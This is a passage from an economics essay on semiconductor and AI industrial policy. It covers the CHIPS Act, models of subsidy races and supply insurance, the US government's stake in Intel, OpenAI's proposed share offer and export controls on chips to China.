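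The study also questions the idea that China's subsidies are exceptional. It treats any cost advantage that the model can't otherwise explain as a production subsidy. By this measure, foundries' costs were below Taiwan's by 6.3 percent in China, 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in South Korea and 4.3 percent in the United States. Announced support from 2010 to 2022 came to about $42 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP in China and $51 in South Korea. The Chinese figure is rough because much of the money comes from provinces, and the estimate of their spending is hard to check. Foundries elsewhere still have to compete with all the capacity China subsidises, even if the support is modest relative to China's economy.

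### When the benefits go abroad

In trade models, national subsidies can disappoint for another reason. In *Profits, Scale Economies, and the Gains from Trade and Industrial Policy* (2023), Ahmad Lashkaripour and Volodymyr Lugovskyy study industries where costs fall as production grows. When one country subsidises such industries alone, it exports more of their goods, which pushes down the world price of those goods. Foreign buyers get much of the benefit, and the country gains little or may even lose. Countries do much better if they subsidise together.

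Posen's argument suggests that governments should agree to compete less for the same factories. This model instead implies that they should agree to subsidise the right industries at the same time, because each has too little reason to do so alone. In the model by Bartelme and co-authors, the gains are modest in any case. Neither model includes factories learning from foreign rivals, and both cover broad industries rather than chips, so they don't settle whether a chip race would be wasteful.

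### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS Act provides $52 billion: $39 billion over five years for building, expanding and equipping factories, and $13 billion for research and training. It also offers a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and equipment. An advanced factory costs more than $20 billion, but a single project can receive at most $3 billion, or more if the president certifies it to Congress.

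The money comes with conditions. Bown and Wang report that the government expected companies to offer good childcare and share any windfall profits with taxpayers. Companies also can't use the money in ways that benefit China or other "countries of concern", which matters to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix because they all have large factories in China. The Act does set aside up to $500 million to support the labour-intensive work of testing and packaging chips in other countries, and the State Department explored partnerships with Panama, Costa Rica and Vietnam.

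Bown and Wang point out that the purpose of chip policy has changed. Governments used to want clusters like Silicon Valley, where companies became more productive by sharing workers, suppliers and ideas. Now they also want to spread production out, because they think it has become too concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips, those below 10 nanometres, and Samsung in South Korea made the other 8 percent. An earthquake or a war could cut off most of the supply. The shortage of 2021, which shut down car factories in the United States and Germany, made the danger more vivid, though it mostly involved simpler chips and had several causes.

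Spreading chip production across countries conflicts with lowering costs through learning. On Irwin and Klenow's learning curve, if the first batch costs 100, a plant that has made four batches produces chips at a cost of 64. If two plants in different countries have made two batches each, the cost is 80. It falls only to about 77 if each plant learns a seventh as much from the other's output as from its own. Spreading production may still be worth the extra cost as insurance.

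It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed, because some of the investment might have happened anyway. The first award, $35 million for the defence contractor BAE Systems, came in December 2023. By then TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron had begun building or expanding factories, though they said publicly that they expected federal money. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, adds that TSMC announced a third factory in Arizona on the day the government listed it to receive $6.6 billion. In 2020, less than 10 percent of TSMC's capacity was outside Taiwan, and none of that was at the leading edge.

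Opinions differ on the results of the CHIPS and Science Act. A contributor to *Will Industrial Policy Survive?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks the United States is well on its way to meeting the Act's goals for making frontier chips at home. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, a paper for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, lists waste, corruption and distorted markets as known drawbacks of industrial policy but still credits the Act with some unambiguous success. *Can Industrial Policy Still Do Big Things?*, also in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a year after Biden left office, his industrial policy, including his infrastructure and clean energy programmes, was widely seen as a failure. The Trump administration has since taken a stake in Intel, so an assessment now has to consider more than the Act's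 original design.

Other governments have responded. Japan gave TSMC over $3 billion for a plant on Kyushu, and Germany committed €5 billion to TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, so three governments are now paying the same company to build outside Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea expanded their own tax credits to keep investment at home. This looks like the race Posen predicted, but without much of the hostility. Bown and Wang note that the United States, Europe and Japan have largely supported each other's subsidies, probably because they share the same worries about China and Taiwan.

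That could change if the new factories produce more chips than buyers want. During the gluts of the 1980s and 1990s, chipmakers demanded import duties against foreign rivals, and governments often agreed. In slides published by the Boston Fed, Dynan (2025) warns that trade measures can provoke retaliation or imitation and, like Davis, worries that subsidies are hard to end.

### Whether a domestic factory secures supply

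Miao's study quantifies the insurance argument. In the model, chipmakers decide where to build before they know whether trade will be open. If it is, they can ship chips anywhere, but otherwise each market gets only the chips made there. Companies consider how this risk affects their profits, but not the harm a shortage would do to American consumers, so the government may have reason to pay for more capacity at home.

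If the risk of disruption is small, the best subsidy is low or zero, because American taxpayers would bear the whole cost while buyers everywhere would benefit from cheaper chips. The best subsidy rises to 16.7 percent of the investment if the risk is 20 percent, and to 25 percent, the rate of the CHIPS Act's tax credit, if the risk is 35 percent. Miao estimates that this 25 percent subsidy raises American welfare from chips by 6 percent. The calculation ignores company profits because the firms that make the most advanced chips are foreign.

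Each period in the model is a quarter of a year, so a 35 percent risk means that trade would close in more than one quarter out of three, and the chance of at least one closure in a given year would be about 82 percent. Few people expect a risk anywhere near that high. Miao does note that a much smaller risk of a permanent break in trade, which is closer to what people fear over Taiwan, would have a similar effect. The 35 percent figure is best read as showing how strong the case for insurance has to be.

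In the model, with a 20 percent risk, a 25 percent American subsidy raises consumer welfare in other countries by 4.6 percent, mostly by speeding up innovation. This assumes that no other country subsidises and that foreign companies building in America face only the costs any builder faces there. When other countries do subsidise, the best American rate also rises, which would keep a subsidy race going.

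Miao also finds that restricting investment in China could backfire. If TSMC and Samsung can't build there, SMIC, China's leading foundry, has the Chinese market to itself whenever trade closes. With a 20 percent risk of closure, this more than doubles what SMIC gains from moving to a more advanced generation of chips. The restrictions reduce its incentive to innovate only if they also more than double its research costs by cutting it off from foreign knowledge.

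Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that a domestic factory provides much insurance. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, he argues that no country can make every chip its industries need, and that whatever causes a global shortage would probably affect domestic factories too. Those factories also depend on other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for the most advanced chips and can shut them down remotely. To be independent, a country would have to produce its own designs, wafers, machines and chemicals. Only the United States, and perhaps China and the European Union, could do this, and it would be enormously expensive. Rajan adds that if every large country subsidises chips, the industry will come to depend on state support, and weak companies will reduce the profits that the leaders need for research.

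This challenges a central assumption in Miao's model, that American factories would keep running when trade stops. If trade stopped everywhere, Rajan would probably be right, and the model would overstate the benefits of a domestic plant. But his argument is weaker for a disaster in one place. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off TSMC's factories there without stopping ASML from servicing machines in Arizona. Shortages can have local causes too. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas shut down chip factories around Austin and made the global shortage worse.

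The Texas storm also illustrates Posen's warning against putting all production in one country, even one's own. He accepts that companies did too little to protect themselves against disruption, but he recommends several sources of supply and, where possible, stockpiles. If the main danger is losing Taiwan, a plant in Japan or Germany could protect American buyers almost as well as one in Arizona, provided those countries kept exporting in a crisis. The case for paying extra to build at home depends largely on how likely they are to stop.

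## What the arguments imply for AI companies, chips and data centres

Few subsidised industries have attracted as much private money as AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned far more for 2026. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories equals about five weeks of their 2025 spending. A general shortage of investment is therefore an unlikely market failure, so a government that wants to support AI has to identify what these companies leave undone.

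A subsidy may pay for things companies would have built anyway. Suppose companies plan ten data centres at 100 each, and nine would be profitable without help. A 25 percent tax credit costs taxpayers 250 and produces one extra data centre. If all ten were profitable, the 250 would go to shareholders. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasoned similarly about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In August 2025 he said Nvidia didn't need financial support, so a federal stake was not under consideration for the time being, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*.

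### Research and knowledge

Research is the most familiar candidate for public funding. When a lab finds a cheaper way to train AI models, rivals can learn from it if the lab publishes the method or an engineer changes jobs, so the lab may do less research than would be best for society. This is a good reason to fund research but a poor one to fund data centres, because rivals learn little when a company builds another one with the same chips.

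In the early 1960s, military and space programmes bought about half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, according to Bown and Wang, but these purchases mattered less once private demand grew rapidly. AI companies already have private customers and hardly need the government as a first buyer. From 1988 the Pentagon also paid $100 million a year for five years to SEMATECH, a consortium in which 14 American chipmakers shared research costs. Bown and Wang report mixed reviews of the consortium, while *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it played a crucial role in restoring American competitiveness in memory chips. A similar consortium would probably be harder to form among AI labs, because they compete on research.

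People who work out a problem for themselves also add to what everyone else knows, and Rodrik (2026) worries that AI could destroy this spillover. His April column, *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us*, discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which AI gives such good answers that people stop learning. Each user is better off, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. In the worst case it disappears, along with the material that AI itself depends on. Rodrik calls this only a theoretical possibility and notes that other assumptions lead to better outcomes. If he is right to worry, the spillover is a reason not to subsidise the use of AI. He proposes new regulation and professional norms, such as disclosing how a researcher used AI.

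### Electricity for data centres

Coordination failure is more plausible for power. A data centre needs electricity, and a power company won't build a plant for customers who may never arrive. In October 2025 the US government signed an agreement with Westinghouse and two partners to begin building $80 billion of nuclear reactors by 2030, partly to meet demand from AI. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, the government will help with financing, land and permits.

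It is less clear that this requires public money. Coordination is hardest when many small investors each wait for the others, but the buyers here include some of the richest companies in the world. They can guarantee the demand themselves by signing long contracts with a power company. Government can help more with permits and shared transmission lines, which no single buyer can provide. Helping with financing is riskier. A reactor runs for decades, and if AI companies need less power than they expected, a federal guarantee leaves taxpayers with a loss that the companies were better placed to foresee.

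### AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them

The other possible failure is in the kind of AI that companies build. Rodrik thinks AI could do the most for workers with the least skill and education, for example by letting junior customer-service agents draw on senior colleagues' experience. Older automation mainly replaced people on assembly lines and in sales or clerical jobs. But employers may not choose AI that helps workers in this way. In a March commentary, Rodrik (2026) argued that it is unsettled whether AI will narrow jobs into closely supervised tasks or broaden them into more sophisticated ones. According to the newspaper's summary, firms often choose technology that tightens managers' control.

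A firm's choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them creates an externality if good jobs benefit people other than the worker and the employer. Suppose a tool that replaces staff earns a firm 10, while one that assists them earns it 8 and keeps jobs worth 5 to the rest of the town. The firm picks the first tool, though the second is worth 13 in total. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 for the second tool would make it more profitable for the firm than the first.

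The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, suggests steering some AI development with grants and DARPA-style competitions. It would also bring taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on buying equipment and software. The tax change looks more practical. To award a grant, officials have to predict whether a product will assist workers or replace them, and the same chatbot can assist workers at one company and replace them at another. A more even tax code would leave that judgement to employers and have less influence on what they choose.

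None of this is a case for subsidising data centres or AI labs, and Rodrik himself has other priorities. In *Towards a New Growth Model*, his slides for a talk in April 2026, Rodrik (2026) lists the weakening of industrialisation as a growth strategy among today's problems and proposes building growth around the green transition and services that employ many people. On the podcast Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, he described Biden's support for advanced chips and Trump's tariffs as different attempts to revive manufacturing.

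### How Washington became Intel's largest shareholder

Since 2025 the US government has increasingly taken ownership stakes in companies. The largest is in Intel, which lost nearly $19 billion in 2024. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. But the government had already promised Intel this money. Intel said that $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants it had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

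Intel's board doesn't seem to have felt free to refuse. According to board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief heard that rejection would have consequences (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

By mid-2026 the government had announced about 30 such deals, worth $26.7 billion. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, note that several departments made the deals and that no single law or agency covers them all. By December the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It may also take a stake in Nvidia. Primack reports that Trump has raised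 the idea and that White House officials want people to take it seriously, although Nvidia has no more need for money now than it did when Bessent ruled out a stake.

### Security and a return for taxpayers

The supply-security argument is strongest for Intel, the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips. CSIS argues that a federal stake provides capital that private investors might not, and may encourage them to invest too. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, dislikes government ownership but called Intel the "least worst option", because the United States can't rely on TSMC and Samsung given their locations. The Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, which quotes him, also reports a poll of finance economists in which, weighted by confidence, 67 percent agreed that federal stakes measurably harm companies' performance and over 80 percent agreed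 that they substantially harm corporate governance.

Harvey's argument justifies helping Intel, but it doesn't explain why the government should take shares, since the grants would have delivered the same money. The usual answer is that taxpayers deserve a return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government should get equity for its money, and Senator Bernie Sanders, from the left, objected to the CHIPS Act on similar grounds in 2022.

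But a return for taxpayers can cancel a grant's incentive to build in the United States. Congress offered the grants because building chip factories costs more there than abroad. Suppose a factory costs 130 at home and 100 abroad. A grant of 30 makes the two equal. If the government takes shares worth 30 in exchange, the company's owners still bear the extra cost, and building abroad looks cheaper again. ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) makes this objection, and it is a good one. Intel's owners did worse than in this example because the government bought its shares for less than the market price. But Intel was already building in Arizona, so the lost incentive matters more for the next company deciding where to put a factory.

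### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI doesn't fit the supply-security argument, because the United States already has several leading AI labs. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had proposed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), a public wealth fund would hold the shares and the government would pay no cash. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. OpenAI wanted other labs to give up shares too, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had indicated it would.

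The aim is to share the profits of AI with the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proposal for a fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. Shared among roughly 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion in OpenAI shares would come to only about $125 each, once. Sanders wants 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies, a stake his office values at $7 trillion and says could pay everyone $1,000 a year. That implies a yearly return of about 5 percent. At the same rate, the OpenAI shares would pay each American about $6 a year.

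OpenAI has no profits to share yet, and its internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Fortune (2026) argued that a government stake in companies losing so much money would be a bailout. That isn't quite right if the companies give the government the shares, because taxpayers pay nothing at first. But Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants investors to think the government is on its side and will give it contracts. If the government did award contracts to protect the value of its shares, the gift could become expensive.

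If OpenAI alone gives the government shares and gains favour in Washington, its rivals have reason to worry. But if every lab gives up the same percentage of non-voting shares, the policy is closer to a tax and would hardly favour one lab over another. In the Kent Clark Center's poll, Jonathan Parker of MIT likened small non-voting stakes to a tax on dividends.

### Lincicome's criticism and the share price

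By June 2026, ten months after the government bought a stake in Intel, the company's share price had risen more than sixfold, and Trump took credit. In August, Lincicome (2026) argued in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the gain proved little and that the wider programme was doing damage. His main complaint is political interference. The government used its special "golden share" in U.S. Steel to stop the company ending production at an old plant in Illinois. When Apple's chief executive asked for an exemption from tariffs, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption, and Trump later announced a deal between Apple and Intel that was still unconfirmed in August.

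If the US government steers customers to Intel, Intel's shares should rise even if its chips are no better. Suppose Apple moves an order to Intel to please the president, although another chipmaker would have done the job for less. Intel's shareholders gain, including the government, but Apple and the other chipmaker together lose more than Intel gains. Intel's share price reflects its gain but not their losses.

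Intel's share price also reflects the AI boom, which lifted other chip companies. Lincicome's institute, Cato, calculated that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had kept pace with the semiconductor industry. He doesn't attribute all of that difference to politics, since Intel's new management has had some success. The figure can't separate the effects of politics and management, and a company can beat its industry for many other reasons.

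Intel's shares then fell almost 40 percent between June and August. Because they had earlier risen sixfold, they were still at about 3.6 times their starting price, and the government had a large gain on paper. Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether the policy worked, because its aim was to secure a domestic supply of advanced chips. The better test is whether Intel's factories can make those chips at a price and quality that customers would choose freely. In August the factory business was still losing money. A high share price could help by letting Intel raise capital cheaply, but only if Intel actually raises the money and spends it well.

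### Conditions, exit and reliance on one firm

The Intel deal also does badly on conditionality. Intel would have received the grants as it met performance milestones, and the government could have reclaimed money if Intel fell short. *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney, 2025) points out that converting the grants into shares removed these protections. The conversion also ended a profit-sharing rule on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received, which would have given taxpayers some return without the government owning shares. The government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. Its main remaining safeguard is the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 percent.

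Tierney, a law professor, objects that taxpayers now carry the risk without control, while Lincicome fears too much government control. Later events support both, because the government gave up its written conditions but kept its informal influence. Unwritten demands are a poor substitute for milestones because outsiders can't check what the government asked for or whether the company delivered it.

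The government's stake in Intel also looks hard to exit. The government bought shares in General Motors and the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis and had sold them by about 2013. Those rescues had a clear end point, when the company could survive alone, but the Intel agreement sets no target for when to sell. Lincicome thinks the government is unlikely to sell, because private investors would take that as a signal to sell too, and he wants Congress to set firm terms for a sale. If he is right, taxpayers may never collect the gain that supporters cite. The U.S. Steel plant is an early sign that the government will find it hard to let a failing operation close.

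Hufbauer and Jung found that backing a single firm gives inconsistent results, which also counts against the deal. Intel has no American rival in advanced chipmaking, but TSMC is building advanced factories in Arizona, and support open to every company that builds in the United States would sustain more than one approach. Lincicome argues that a stake in one company may also make it harder for the others to raise money, because investors see rivals without government backing as riskier.

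Economists who disagree about industrial policy in general agree in criticising the Trump administration's approach. When a White House adviser said in August 2025 that the government would take more stakes in companies, Adam Posen asked on X whether anyone had voted for this and compared it to *Animal Farm* (CBS News, August 2025). Hufbauer told the Washington Examiner's *List* that the main precedent for Trump's interventions was federal control of industry in the Second World War, and that most American industrial policy had used subsidies or tariffs. Mariana Mazzucato, who wants a more active state, told Marketplace (2025) that the administration's approach would hurt American competitiveness. Krueger (2025), a longtime critic of state intervention, wrote that the administration seemed "intent on picking losers".

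### Export controls as industrial policy

Export controls are meant to keep a lead by holding a competitor back, so they cost the government little money. But Washington now earns money from relaxing them. In August 2025 it required Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from sales to China in return for export licences, as ITIF's *Don't Let Washington Turn Tech Companies Into Amtrak* (2025) describes. The fee doesn't reduce any danger in selling a chip to China, but it gives the government a financial reason to allow the sale. A stake in Nvidia would add to this conflict of interest, since the government would own part of a company whose sales it is supposed to restrict.

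Export controls can also help the industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Chinese chipmakers, which then gain revenue and production experience. Something similar happened after Japan agreed in 1986, under American pressure, to limit its chip exports. The agreement was meant to help American producers, but according to Bown and Wang it also made room for newcomers elsewhere by pushing up prices. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999, and Taiwan's doubled in the 1990s. The South Korean and Taiwanese industries also had government support, so the agreement was only part of the reason.

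The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, so the controls haven't held Chinese developers back very far. But Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so the gap doesn't show what they could do with Chinese chips alone. A rule that took effect in November restricts their access to those data centres. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

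Moonshot's forecast suggests that Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace Nvidia, which supports the case for the controls in the short run. It also gives Chinese labs a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers and help them improve. If those suppliers catch up within a few years, the controls will have given the United States some extra time but also a stronger competitor. The value of that time depends on how American companies use it.
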